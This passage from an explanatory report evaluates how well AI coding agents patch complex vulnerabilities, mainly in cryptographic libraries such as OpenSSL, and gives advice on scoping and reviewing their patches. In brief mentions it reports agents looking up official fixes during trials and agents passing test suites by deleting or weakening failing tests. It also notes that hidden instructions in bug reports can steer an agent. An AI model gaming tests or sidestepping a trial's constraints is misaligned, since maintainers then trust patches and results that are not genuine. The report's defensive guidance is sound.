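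*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports the lowest rates. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The new research team at 1Password, the password manager company, published the study in August 2026 and updated it in October. The team chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Spring AI framework and Google's Gemini CLI. It required each official fix to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. All six vulnerabilities became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

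The team tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as coding agents. It gave each model nine different prompts per vulnerability in three working arrangements: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches. The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts the remaining 6,080 into five classes:

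| Class | Original vulnerability | Other effects of the patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Fixed | None that matter | 26.0% |
| S2 | Fixed | Wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| S3 | Not fixed | No new vulnerability | 53.9% for S3, S4 and S5 together |
| S4 | Fixed | Adds a new vulnerability | |
| S5 | Not fixed | Adds a new vulnerability | |

Some patches in S2 rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. More than a third of the patches in S1 and S2 were what 1Password calls fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. A fragile patch may work for years, but it fails if someone finds an input its author didn't think of. In Spring AI, the vulnerable code passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions and could therefore run an attacker's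 commands. Both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the input, but the sound repair was to replace the component with a restricted one that cannot run such commands.

Even when the prompt contained only correct information about the cause and the repair, only 31% of the patches were clean. When the prompt was wrong about either, the rate fell to 15%. This matters to maintainers because vulnerability reports often include the reporter's guess at the cause, and the reporter may be another AI system.

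### How far to trust the FLAWED figures

Critics have objected most strongly to the grading. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, working with fresh context, and another from the other model. The published rates average the two. A blind spot that the models share could therefore affect both the patch and its grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post whose accusations go well beyond the evidence, cites figures from the body of the August paper showing that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

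In the Linux case, the kernel developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a boundary wrong by a single unit, which they corrected in their next commit. The graders used the first fix as the model answer. A later comparison of the code found the same error in 248 of the AI-written patches, of which the graders had caught 24. The August paper reported that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability. Counting the 224 that the graders missed would raise that to roughly 8%.

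In the Chrome case, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the vulnerability elsewhere in the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean. So the known grading errors made the models look better than they were. The graders may have been too harsh on the other vulnerabilities, but these two cases give no reason to think the true clean rate is much above 26%.

The choice of vulnerabilities matters more. 1Password looked for complex repairs, and its rates reflect that. Models do much better on easier tasks. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) tested models on short samples of insecure code, and the best model repaired 90% of them. The models did best where one standard replacement exists, such as a strong password hash or a cryptographic source of random numbers. The paper scored repairs by searching for known text patterns, which is a weak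 check, but the contrast with FLAWED is too large for the checking alone to explain.

FLAWED also covers only six vulnerabilities, although it contains thousands of patches. 1Password reports that results differed widely between the six, so a different set could have produced a very different average.

The agents also worked with default settings and cost limits, which 1Password accepts may have held them back. It says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. An average attempt, including validation, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. Raising the cost limit alone would probably not have helped much, since success rates rose by only one to three points when Shen and colleagues raised their limit from $5 to $25 per task for three agents. Better feedback might help more. Anthropic told 1Password that verification should rest on running the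 code instead of inspecting it, and that experts should still make the final review.

The studies also didn't test experienced developers on the same vulnerabilities under the same conditions, so the rates can't show whether agents are worse than people. Human fixes fail too, as OpenSSL's Lucky Thirteen patch did. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, includes incomplete repairs and repairs that introduced new defects. For CVE-2018-7191, developers added a check on a device's name and later had to correct the check and fix a new vulnerability.

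The FLAWED paper presents a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet as an example of the limits of AI-written fixes. flyingpenguin points out that the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the server. One case each way is too little evidence to show who writes better patches, but the freenginx case suggests that a maintainer's rewrite needs as much checking as the agent's original.

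Newer models write correct patches more often. Le and colleagues measured this progress, and Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) also found steady improvement since 2025 on vulnerabilities from the US competition that produced Buttercup. Team Atlanta, whose own system competed, read the patches by hand to find those that passed every automated check without fixing the flaw. On PatchBench, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent raised the success rate from 42.3% to 58.2%. The models in all these studies already have successors, so today's rates are probably higher, though how much higher on hard vulnerabilities is unknown.

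### Cryptographic code written from scratch

Two other studies looked at cryptography directly, but they asked models to write new programs instead of repairing existing libraries. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 150 short Python tasks, such as encrypting a message or checking a certificate. Each task came in three versions: one encouraged an insecure shortcut, one gave no security advice, and one asked for good practice and forbade known mistakes. Each model answered every prompt five times.

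Across all three prompt versions, 56% to 89% of programs contained at least one vulnerability, depending on the model. The paper's impact statement gives that range for the security-minded prompts, but its detailed results give 51% to 88% for those. The pooled rate for all seven models fell only from 76.9% with the insecure prompts to 71.7% with the security-minded ones. Models often avoided the mistake named in the prompt but made a different one. For example, a program might use a fresh random value for each message, as requested, but leave out the authentication tag.

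These rates should be read with some caution. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did the grading, and its grades matched a human check of 210 programs about 86% of the time. The list of 58 vulnerability types ranges from disabled certificate checks, which are disastrous, to keeping a password in memory longer than necessary. Oddly, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small 2024 model, had the lowest rate, and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest. Sonnet may have written longer programs with more in them to criticise, but the study doesn't test that.

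The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025. The others were a coding version of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two more small open models, including CodeLlama, from 2023.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested even older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder. The researchers collected 240 Rust programs that were supposed to encrypt and decrypt data with one of two common ciphers, but only 56 compiled. The most frequent cause of failure was a call to a function that the researchers classed as non-existent.

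The researchers' analysis tool flagged 32 of the 56 working programs, all for the same moderate fault. If decryption failed, the program stopped abruptly, which could let an attacker crash it with a damaged message. Two of the programs also had a critical flaw. One contained its secret key in the source code, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a value that must never repeat under one key. CodeQL, a widely used general tool for finding security errors, missed both critical flaws and raised two false alarms.

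The low compilation rate is weak evidence of how current agents would perform, because they can run the compiler and correct their mistakes, while these models got a single attempt. The researchers also set the models to give the most predictable answer each time, so ten requests with the same prompt were likely to produce similar programs. This makes the sample less varied than one would expect from 240 programs.

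Neither study shows how often a current agent would break OpenSSL. Writing a small program that calls a cryptographic library is different from editing the library, where the agent has existing code, conventions and tests to work from. Asking for secure code barely reduced the number of flawed programs, which is the most useful result for a maintainer. In PatchBench, the instruction to fix root causes had a similarly limited effect. Both instructions can go in the prompt, but they don't justify a less careful review.

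### Why accepted OpenSSL fixes are not a success rate

OpenSSL has accepted at least fifteen fixes with a named author from AISLE, Anthropic or Trail of Bits. That total includes only fixes that passed review, while the studies include every patch the agents produced, so it does not contradict a study in which only 26% of patches were clean.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from the credits, because OpenSSL doesn't publish how many AI-written patches its developers turned down, or how many drafts a company discarded before submitting one. If an agent writes 100 patches and reviewers accept exactly the 26 that are correct, every accepted patch is correct, but the agent's success rate is 26%.

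OpenSSL's developers also refined or co-wrote some of the accepted fixes, whereas most of the studies graded the agent's unaided work. In one such study, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of general software repairs, and found that they would have rejected many. METR warns that this is not a fair comparison with human developers, because the models had one attempt, while developers usually revise their work after feedback.

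The vulnerabilities also differ. 1Password chose severe ones with complicated repairs, and Shen and colleagues chose ones with misleading crash reports. OpenSSL rated nearly all the flaws behind the fifteen fixes as Low severity, and some repairs were as simple as adding a missing comparison. Agents may well do much better on such cases.

Patch the Planet comes closer to publishing the figures needed for a success rate. By its launch in June, Trail of Bits had opened 64 public pull requests, and maintainers had merged 37 (58%). That percentage isn't a success rate either, because many of the rest were still under review, not all of the 64 were security fixes, and the count leaves out most of the private security work.

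Acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct either, as the Lucky Thirteen fix showed. Most of the AI-written fixes are less than a year old. Nobody has reported a serious fault in them, which is encouraging but gives little assurance that they handle rare inputs correctly.

There is no figure for how often agents' patches to a mature cryptographic library are correct before anyone reviews them. A project could estimate this for its own code using the tools 1Password has released. 1Password suggests that teams run them on vulnerabilities they have already fixed and compare the results with the known fixes. OpenSSL's published CVEs would provide plenty of cases.

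An agent can easily spoil such a trial by looking up the fix. In experiments by Le and colleagues, one agent downloaded the official fix from the web and another found the answer in the project's version history. A fair trial would use flaws fixed after the model's training ended, remove the project's later version history and cut off internet access. It would also need tests that try to get forged signatures and invalid certificates accepted, because most published benchmarks test mainly for crashes, and the worst mistakes in cryptographic code often don't cause any.

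## Choosing how much the agent may change

An agent's patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, so a maintainer has good reason to limit what the agent changes. An agent can do anything from pointing out a faulty line to replacing a whole module. An auditable patch, which is usually short but doesn't have to be, is a sensible default for most repairs to a cryptographic library. In the most delicate code, it is safer for the agent to find the fault and a person to write the fix.

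### Five levels of delegation

| Task | What the agent returns | Library code it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | An explanation of the fault, ideally with a failing test | Ciphers, signature arithmetic, random numbers, anything constant-time |
| Draft | A fix that a person rewrites | Certificate verification, the TLS handshake, key handling |
| Patch | A finished change with a single purpose | Parsers, memory errors, error messages, command-line tools |
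| Refactor | Reorganised code that should behave as before | Test tools, build scripts, example programs |
| Rewrite | A new module in place of the old one | Self-contained algorithms with an exact specification and a strong independent check |

No study has tested where these boundaries should lie. They are based on how each kind of code fails and how easily a person can check the result. Ordinary tests can miss a timing leak or a weak random number generator. An agent that only locates faults in such code can't add new ones.

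Certificate verification depends heavily on standards and on what other functions assume, as in Botan's `certificate_known`. A draft is useful there because it shows the agent's diagnosis, and the person who rewrites it has to understand the flaw. Many parser and memory errors have a local, familiar repair, such as adding a missing length check, so a reviewer can judge a finished patch.

Refactoring is harder to review than it looks because the diff marks almost all moved code as changed, making one altered condition easy to miss. OpenSSL's 3.5.0 error came from refactoring a command-line tool, so even low-risk code needs tests of what it must reject before an agent refactors it. A rewrite can also lose a check from the old code, as Java's did. For some algorithms, a machine-checked proof can make a rewrite easier to trust.

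An edit's effect matters more than which file it is in. Correcting an error message in certificate code may be a simple patch, while a one-line change to a parser's return value may affect every program that calls the parser.

OpenSSL's August 2026 advisory includes examples of two of these arrangements. Casal, working with OpenAI, reported the error-message flaw and wrote its fix. Mraz says that Casal and OpenAI reported another crash the same day, in connections that use bare public keys instead of certificates, but that Viktor Dukhovni wrote that fix.

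### Three bugs in a new signature algorithm

The best-documented case for letting an agent only locate faults is in Filippo Valsorda's *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* (2025), which describes three experiments with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm he was adding to Go's standard library. He had written the code in four days, and its verification function rejected every valid signature. After debugging while tired for half an hour, he gave the problem to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1.

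An ML-DSA signer computes a list of numbers, takes the high bits of each, and hashes them together with the message. The verifier reconstructs the same high bits from the signature and checks that the hash matches. Valsorda had written a single signing function that extracted the high bits and encoded them for the hash. He reused it in verification, where an earlier step had already extracted the high bits, so his code extracted them twice and the hashes never matched.

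Claude read the code and found the mistake within minutes. It wrote a small test that repeated half of the verification to confirm its diagnosis, then produced a fix that passed the tests. Valsorda called the fix mediocre and threw it away. He instead changed the encoding function to take high bits as input and gave them a different type, which made the code clearer and avoided a needless conversion.

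For the other two experiments, Valsorda went back to an earlier version of the code with two bugs that he had already fixed. In one, he had miscalculated the values of 1 and −1 in Montgomery form, which multiplies numbers by a fixed factor to speed up modular arithmetic. ML-DSA discards any candidate signature that could reveal information about the key and tries again, and with the wrong constants the signing code never stopped trying. Valsorda had taken an hour or two to find this bug. Claude found it faster by printing intermediate values, much as he had. It then stopped, although he had asked it to get the tests to pass and they were still failing.

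In a fresh session, Claude found the remaining bug, a value in the signature that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. Valsorda had found this one easier than the constants, but Claude took longer and followed some wrong leads first. Its proposed fix corrected the length of the memory allocation but not the capacity. None of Claude's three fixes was added to the library.

Three bugs in one person's code are a small sample, and Valsorda discloses that Anthropic had given him a free subscription. He says Claude had no help, but his prompts narrowed the search. In the first experiment, he told it which intermediate value differed between signing and verification. All three bugs also made valid operations fail, so a test exposed them from the start, whereas the worst mistakes in cryptographic libraries usually let valid operations succeed.

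Valsorda argues that nobody needs to trust an agent that only locates bugs, because the developer then reasons about the code and writes the fix. That works when the agent reports a bug, since a person can confirm it, but confirming a report that a function has no bugs would require a person to repeat the whole search.

### The argument for small patches

When the agent does write the final code, the case for keeping its patch small rests on four claims.

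A reviewer can check a small patch completely, including the functions that call the changed code, the functions it calls, and any data they share. The work can grow faster than the number of edits because edits can affect one another. Ten separate changes form 45 pairs that might interact, compared with one pair for two changes. Most pairs will be harmless, but the reviewer has to understand each change well enough to rule out a harmful interaction.

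A small patch also has a purpose that its author can state precisely enough for someone to prove it wrong. For example, a function in OpenSSL's code for encrypted messages always read the second to seventh bytes of a buffer. Pajkovsky (2026), in *cms*, explains that the buffer therefore had to hold at least seven bytes, but an earlier check required only twice the cipher's block length. A block length of 3 would allow a buffer of only 6 bytes, so the patch rejects block lengths below 4, which ensures at least 8. A reviewer can verify that arithmetic and then ask whether every changed line serves the stated purpose. That second check would exclude very little if an agent described its patch as "improving robustness", because almost any line would fit.

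Developers can find and undo a faulty patch more easily when it did only one thing. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, can search a project's history by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Searching a thousand changes this way takes about ten tests, and if the search ends at a short, single-purpose patch, the developers have little left to read. But the search needs a test that exposes the fault. Undoing a security fix also brings back the flaw it repaired. If OpenSSL had simply removed its Lucky Thirteen patch, for example, the timing leak would have returned.

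Finally, a small patch leaves most unrelated behaviour alone. Suppose each edit independently has a 1% chance of causing a silent fault. Ten edits have about a 10% chance of causing at least one, whether they arrive in one patch or ten. Splitting the work can make faults easier to catch, but the agent has fewer chances to introduce one only if it leaves out unnecessary edits. This is the strongest reason to forbid an agent from tidying code while it fixes a vulnerability.

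### What the studies can and cannot show

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, looked for new vulnerabilities in AI-written patches for more than 20,000 reported issues in Python projects. They ran three scanning tools on each file before and after the patch. If at least two tools flagged something new in the same file, one of the researchers checked the findings by hand. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the developers' own patches for the same issues introduced 12.

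Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. The difference was much larger for OpenHands, an agent that can run commands and create files freely. Its vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches. But OpenHands had only eleven vulnerable patches, and one was more than 500,000 lines long. Vulnerable patches also tended to change more files for three other agents, which had two to four vulnerable patches each.

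The results for line counts are much less clear. Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer lines of Python than average, about 1,741 against 2,218. An earlier draft, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, reported that they contained more, 107 against 82. The newer averages are very high for patches of one or two files, probably because they count whole files, which the researchers asked Llama to return. Neither version is good evidence about edit length.

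Sajadi and colleagues describe the link between file counts and vulnerabilities only as an association, and it doesn't prove that changing more files causes vulnerabilities. The researchers gave Llama the files that developers had changed to fix each issue, so a patch with more files often addressed a problem that needed wider changes. Such problems may be harder to solve safely. More files also give the scanners more places to find something.

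Two of their examples show how an unnecessarily broad change can create a flaw. The web framework Django produced invalid database queries when a validation rule included a sort order. Its developers fixed this by removing the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead replaced the validation code with handwritten SQL and inserted field names directly into the query, which bypassed Django's usual protection against malicious input. In the other example, Llama had to improve password hashing. It replaced a scheme based on Argon2, a function designed for passwords, with a new one built around SHA-256, which is fast enough to let attackers guess passwords quickly. It could have upgraded the existing scheme instead.

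For cryptographic libraries themselves, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, compared four OpenSSL versions released between 2005 and 2015. They counted the vulnerabilities that each version introduced and the net number of lines it added:

| OpenSSL version | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
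| 1.0.0 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.12 |

That is roughly one known vulnerability per thousand lines. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines and vulnerabilities, but the correlation calculated from their table is only 0.4. With four versions, a correlation of 0.4 or higher would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The rate also describes whole releases. Applying it to a five-line patch gives 0.005 expected vulnerabilities, but that doesn't measure the risk of deleting a particular line from a random number generator.

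Blessing and colleagues have better evidence from two offshoots of OpenSSL. In 2014, after the Heartbleed vulnerability let attackers read servers' memory, the OpenBSD project created LibreSSL and Google created BoringSSL. LibreSSL dropped 22% of OpenSSL's code and BoringSSL about 70%. OpenSSL then contained 59 vulnerabilities that nobody found until after both offshoots were released. LibreSSL had removed 15 of them (25%) and BoringSSL 24 (41%).

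Here the cause is clear, because a library can't contain a flaw in code that it no longer has. But the comparison is between library sizes, not patch sizes, and both teams got this benefit by making enormous changes. The researchers also didn't count any new flaws that those changes introduced. The study's published version, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), describes the general link between complexity and insecurity as a correlation. It also reports that more than a third of the vulnerabilities were in code for TLS and its predecessor SSL, which is another reason for caution with that code.

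The purpose of a change may tell a maintainer more than its length. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for potential breaking changes, such as a renamed function or a removed parameter, in pull requests to Python projects. The percentages are shares of changed files:

| Type of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
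| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, or routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Across all tasks, agents made breaking changes at a lower rate than people, 3.45% against 7.40%. This doesn't show that agents are safer, because the two groups were probably doing different work. People's pull requests had about 36 relevant file changes each, and agents' had about five. Comparing agents' results across tasks is more useful here. Agents made breaking changes 2.5 times as often when refactoring as when fixing bugs.

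Some of those changes may have been deliberate, since refactoring often aims to improve an interface. The tool also couldn't detect a function that kept its name and parameters but began to accept forged signatures. In C, the kind of breaking change it counted often stops a program from compiling, so developers notice it. The figures are at best a rough sign of how often agents disturb code that other code depends on.

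Ferdous and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more than 53% of agents' refactoring happened in commits made mainly for another purpose. A maintainer who asks only for a bug fix may therefore also get some of this riskier work.

To establish cause, researchers would have to have agents fix the same flaws under both narrow and broad instructions, then review the results equally carefully before comparing them. None of these studies did that, so the main argument for small patches is still that they are easier for a reviewer to check.

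### When a narrow patch is the wrong one

The most serious objection to a narrow patch is that it may treat only a symptom. The PatchBench study found this repeatedly, and it can also happen when the developer understands the cause. In the Rust package that lets programs call OpenSSL, several functions allocated too little memory for the output of padded AES key wrap, a method of encrypting one key with another. OpenSSL could write up to seven bytes past the end of the buffer. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-44662* lists three affected functions. The developers fixed those but overlooked a fourth, `cipher_update_inplace`, which had the same fault. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42029 · Crates.Io · Openssl* (2026) records that it needed its own CVE in May 2026.

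The first Rust fix was too narrow, but a reviewer could have checked every line of it and found nothing wrong. Discovering the problem required searching for other code that made the same assumption. A limit on patch size should therefore never stop an agent from reporting related faults, even if a person then decides whether they belong in the same patch.

A series of small patches can also do damage that isn't visible in any single patch. Suppose one patch moves a length check out of a parsing function and into its only caller, to avoid checking twice. A month later, another patch adds a second caller without the check. Both diffs look reasonable, but together they let unchecked input through. Botan's flaw arose in a similar way, when new code relied on an old function to do something it had never done. Agents make this problem worse because they can produce many patches in a day.

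Maintainers can reduce the risk by recording such assumptions in the code, preferably as a check that fails when someone violates them. They can also review all the changes between the last release and the next one together. If an agent proposes dividing a large job into parts, maintainers should ask for the whole plan before accepting the first part. Otherwise they may approve several harmless steps towards a design they would have refused.

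Some improvements need wide changes. Adding a post-quantum algorithm to TLS requires editing more than one function, and a rule against large patches would have prevented BoringSSL's deletions. Valsorda rejected a fix that passed the tests because he preferred to change how two parts of the code fitted together. A developer can often split such work into a refactoring that preserves behaviour and a later patch that changes it, so a reviewer can check one thing at a time. If a change can't be split, ordinary review may not be enough, and the maintainer needs stronger evidence, such as a systematic comparison with the old code.

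### What counts as small: two OpenSSL fixes

These objections are strongest against a limit on the number of lines. A better definition is that a patch is small if its author can state its purpose in one sentence and a reviewer can list and check everything it relies on or may affect. A patch that adds 300 lines of test data can be small by this definition, but Debian's deletion of one line from the random number generator was not, because it affected every key the library made.

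Two flaws from OpenSSL's August 2026 advisory show the difference. CVE-2026-63073 was the error message that used a sender's name as its template. In C, such a template can contain codes like `%s`, which tells the program to insert a piece of text supplied separately. If the sender's name contained a code of this kind, OpenSSL looked for text that nobody had supplied and could crash. In simplified form, the standard repair changes

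```
ERR_raise_data(library, reason, name);
```

to

```
ERR_raise_data(library, reason, "%s", name);
```

OSV's *Untrusted Sender DN Used as Format String in CMP Response Validation*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, places the fix in one function of one file. The fix simply treats the sender's name as text, so any percent signs in it are now ordinary characters. It affects a single error message, and the reviewer needs no knowledge of certificates or encryption.

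Besides the changed line, the reviewer still has to check whether other code contains the same mistake, although a text search or a compiler warning can find most calls that don't use a fixed template. The reviewer also has to check that the fix is right in each of the four affected release series, for which OpenSSL (2026) lists separate commits.

CVE-2026-63072 took more work to check. The bug was in the code that decrypts CMS messages, a format used for encrypted mail. The sender encrypts the message with a fresh key and wraps that key so that only the recipient can recover it. OpenSSL's decryption code called the unwrapping routine once to get the length of the recovered key, allocated that much memory, and called the routine again to unwrap the key. For padded AES key wrap, the routine could write and erase more bytes than the length it had returned. By altering one byte of a valid message,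 an attacker could make the recipient's program use the padded method. The unwrapping then failed, and the program wrote eight zero bytes past the end of its buffer.

The fix allocates enough memory for the worst case. That purpose is just as easy to state, but the changed lines don't show what the worst case is. A reviewer has to find every place where the unwrapping routine writes to the buffer, including the clean-up code that runs after a failure, then calculate the largest possible write and compare it with the new allocation. They also have to confirm that the program still treats only the recovered bytes as the key, because the buffer may now be longer than the key.

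The flaw affected two types of recipient, one using elliptic-curve key agreement and the other the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-63072*, an AI-generated page that reproduces part of the diff, lists matching changes in two files, `cms_kari.c` and `cms_kemri.c`. This fits OpenSSL's own description. An agent that could edit only the first file might have produced a neat patch that left ML-KEM users exposed.

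A change to the unwrapping routine could have protected all its callers, but a reviewer would then have had to consider every program that used it. OpenSSL changed the CMS code instead, which limited the patch's reach but left other callers responsible for their own buffers. Daniel Kubec wrote the fix, and OpenSSL (2026) lists commits for five release series. Both fixes pass the test for a small patch, but a reviewer could approve the error message fix almost on sight, while the buffer fix required a close reading of code that the patch didn't change.

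### Writing the agent's brief

A maintainer can set these limits in a written brief before the agent starts. The brief should give the suspected root cause, the files the agent may edit, the invariants it must preserve, the tests it may not touch, and a ban on unrelated clean-up. An invariant is a condition that has to remain true after the change. For the CMS flaw, a brief could look like this:

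| Part of the brief | Instructions for the CMS buffer flaw |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The unwrapping routine can write more bytes than its size query reports. Confirm this in the code before editing, and stop if it is wrong. |
| Files | Edit only `cms_kari.c` and `cms_kemri.c`. Read any file. List other callers that make the same mistake, but do not change them. |
| Invariants | Valid messages decrypt to the same bytes. Failed unwrapping still returns an error and erases any partial key. The reported key length excludes spare buffer space. |
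| Tests | Do not edit, disable or delete existing tests. Propose new ones separately. |
| Clean-up | Do not rename, reformat or move code, and do not fix other bugs. |

The maintainer should take the most care when describing the root cause in the brief, since wrong guidance roughly halved the share of clean patches in 1Password's study. If the maintainer has only a theory, they should label it as one and ask the agent to check it against the code. They should also write the brief themselves instead of pasting in the vulnerability report. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns that outsiders can hide instructions in bug reports and comments, which an agent may follow.

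The invariants show the agent what a correct fix looks like, which a crash report often doesn't. Sajadi and colleagues report that only 40 of the 101 bug reports behind Llama's vulnerable patches described the expected behaviour. They give no matching figure for the harmless patches, so the omission may not have caused the vulnerabilities. But without a stated invariant, the only definite thing the agent and the reviewer can check is whether the crash has stopped.

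Software should enforce the limits on files and tests wherever possible. PatchBench's agents often failed to fix the root cause despite being instructed twice to fix it, so an instruction not to edit a file may not be reliable. OWASP recommends giving the agent a list of permitted files and automatically flagging any change outside the requested scope. It warns that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting a failing test, weakening its checks, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. For cryptographic operations, it recommends that people write the security-critical tests.

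Sometimes the agent will find that the brief is too narrow, perhaps because a third file contains the same fault. It should then report the evidence and leave that file unchanged. The maintainer can widen the brief, ask for a second patch or take over the repair. In each case, a person decides how far the change should reach before anyone writes the code.

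## Reviewing the patch: what people and AI reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers are fairly good at spotting faults that show in a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size. They are much worse at noticing that code accepts data it should refuse, which is often the more dangerous mistake in a cryptographic library. They do better when asked to look for security problems. AI reviewers have found serious flaws in cryptographic libraries, but they often misjudge how much a flaw matters. Their approval of a patch is also much weaker evidence than a bug they can demonstrate.

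### An order for reading a patch

Suppose an imaginary library has a function, `verify_message`, that checks the signature at the end of a message. It returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. The function crashes on messages shorter than a signature, so an agent adds two lines at the top:

```
if (msg_len < SIG_LEN)
    return -1;
```

The crash stops and the tests pass. A reviewer could then work through the patch in this order:

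1. Write one sentence stating what the patch should achieve, using the brief and not the agent's summary. Here it would be "reject any message too short to contain a signature". Google has a second engineer confirm that each change does what its author claims. For security code, the claim should include what the code must refuse.

2. Read the whole function in its old form before looking at the diff. Note what each return value means, what earlier code has already checked, and which secrets the function must erase. In the example, the old function returns only 1 or 0.

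3. Trace every return value and error path in the new version. The patch adds a third result, −1, and nobody has defined what it means. Apple's duplicated jump would have shown up at this step, because it led to an exit that reported success.

4. List the callers and check how each one uses the result. Suppose one contains `if (!verify_message(msg, msg_len, key)) return REJECT;`. In C, any number except 0 counts as true, so this line rejects a message only when the result is 0. After a −1, the caller carries on as if the signature were valid. A text search finds most callers but can miss calls through macros or function pointers.

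5. Look for removed or weakened checks. Read the deleted lines on their own and find the new code that does the same job. Then look for conditions that have become looser, such as a comparison of whole certificates that now compares only names. Git can colour moved lines differently from new ones, which helps with longer diffs.

6. Compare the function with the standard it implements. For each condition that the standard places on an input, find the line that enforces it. This can expose a check that was missing even before the patch.

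7. Read the agent's explanation last. By then the reviewer should be able to explain the patch without help, and any difference between the two explanations is worth a question. Someone who reads a fluent explanation first may only look for signs that it is right.

Returning 0 instead of −1 would fix the example. The two new lines looked sensible, and a test that replayed the original crash would have passed, so the reviewer could find the mistake only by reading the caller.

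No experiment has tested this order. It is based on how past flaws went unnoticed, as most of them depended on code outside the diff. The last step resembles a rule from SRLabs, a security research company. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends that AI-written changes to authorization and other sensitive logic have a reviewer who can explain them without relying on a tool's output.

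### What human reviewers usually do

Most research on code review predates coding agents. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied nine million changes that Google's developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. Most changes received no comments apart from the approval.

The researchers also surveyed 44 developers about a recent review. All of them considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said that the reviewers had found a bug. This fits with what one of Google's first employees told the researchers, that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand.

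A maintainer of a cryptographic library therefore can't assume that an approval means someone searched for flaws. Google's developers were least satisfied with reviews of very small changes, such as one word or two lines. A quick look at such changes is probably enough in most software, but reviewing two lines of a random number generator or a signature check may take an afternoon. The researchers did not interview developers who work with specialist security reviewers, so Google may well examine its own cryptographic code more closely.

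Google's *Small CLs*, a guide to preparing patches, advises that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large. A 200-line change may be fine in one file but too large if spread across 50. Reviewers may refuse a patch for its size alone. The guide treats focus as more important than line count and recommends submitting refactoring separately, but it allows a small clean-up, such as renaming a local variable, in a bug fix. That exception makes less sense for an agent, which can easily submit the clean-up later.

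### Which flaws reviewers miss

Some evidence suggests that larger changes are riskier. Bosu, Carver and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. The likelihood of a vulnerability rose with the number of lines changed and was higher in modified files than in new ones. Experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable code, but changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. The search relied on reviewers' comments, so it found only flaws that a reviewer had noticed.

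For the flaws that reviewers overlook, the best source is Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* They compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through. The results differed enormously by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
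| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Poor validation of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Poor verification that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

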